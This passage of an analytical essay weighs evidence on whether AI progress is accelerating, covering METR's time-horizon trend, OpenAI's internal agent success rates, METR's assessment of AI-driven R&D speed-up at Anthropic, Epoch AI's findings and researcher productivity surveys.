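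In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection that applies to every AI benchmark. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI has units that always represent the same gain in capability. A higher score can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If Lewis is right, nobody can say whether AI capability itself is growing exponentially.

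Changing the scale can even remove a singularity. Suppose a time horizon h goes to infinity in 2030. The quantity h/(1 + h) ranks models in the same order, but it only rises to 1 in 2030, so it has no singularity.

The objection is strongest against general claims about "capability". It is weaker against claims about a quantity that matters in itself, such as the cost of software or the number of months a company needs to build a better model. The time horizon is in between, because hours of human work are a real unit, but a tenfold increase in hours doesn't always require the same improvement.

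### Do the benchmarks match real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI. He concluded that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. The length of tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

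The data he uses for OpenAI come from the company's own reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

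Putting these figures into METR's formula gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success on the longer tasks improved more than the formula predicts. These numbers are very uncertain, especially the 80% horizons, which lie far outside the range of the data. But they suggest how Naam could find slow growth at 80% while agents were improving quickly on long tasks. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

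The difference between 2 hours at OpenAI and 27 hours on METR's tasks comes partly from who does the work. An OpenAI researcher who knows a project may finish in 2 hours what would take METR's contractors a day. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down.

Even so, Naam is right that a benchmark score doesn't translate directly into useful work. If the gap stayed at a factor of about 12, AI would reach each level in real work about a year after reaching it on the benchmark, at METR's current pace. If the gap kept growing, as he believes, the benchmark trend would be a poor guide to when AI will transform research or the economy.

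METR has begun to test AI models on work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so their judgement may be lagging without having reached a limit.

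### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks examining data and interviewing staff there, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall estimate was a doubling of speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

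METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the speed-up in AI progress. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of it came from using AI in research. If so, using AI would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

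Outsiders can't check that figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That may be a good reason to keep them secret, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

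The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that argument. He considers the speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Naam found AI far behind the same scenario, but he looked at the length of tasks in real work rather than the pace of research, which Zvi considered.

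In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. But one would expect some difference between 12 and 1.9 if running experiments, getting computing power and making decisions still take time. Most of the gain came from people using AI as an assistant, and AI did little research entirely on its own.

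METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate progress because its tasks are easy to check, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. On the other hand, the speed-up could increase as AI takes over more research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this either.

The study supports the claim that progress has accelerated, and it suggests a mechanism that could keep it accelerating. But it compares only two periods, so it can't establish the shape of the curve. The same problem arises in Garfinkel's imaginary world, where growth changes only once but a fitted curve still heads for infinity. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. Progress could equally stay at about twice its old speed. The outcome depends on r, the returns to research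 effort, and a 1.9-fold speed-up isn't enough to determine whether r is above 1.

The acceleration goes beyond Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no clear acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but that result may not mean much, because models can't use outside tools in the test and its data cover only a short period. Still, Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

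### How much research can AI do alone?

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the 12-fold gain Anthropic's employees reported, though the surveys covered different companies and models.

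Researchers at OpenAI are also using agents much more. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. But McCandlish summed up METR's findings about Anthropic by saying that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models.

All this is evidence against the view that AI can already take over research. It is weaker evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating, because agents' success rates at OpenAI rose considerably in seven months. A more direct test of the feedback loop would be to ask models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers discovered after the models were trained. If several successive generations of models achieved a growing share of the human method's gain, that would be much stronger evidence than any fitted curve so far that the loop would run without people.
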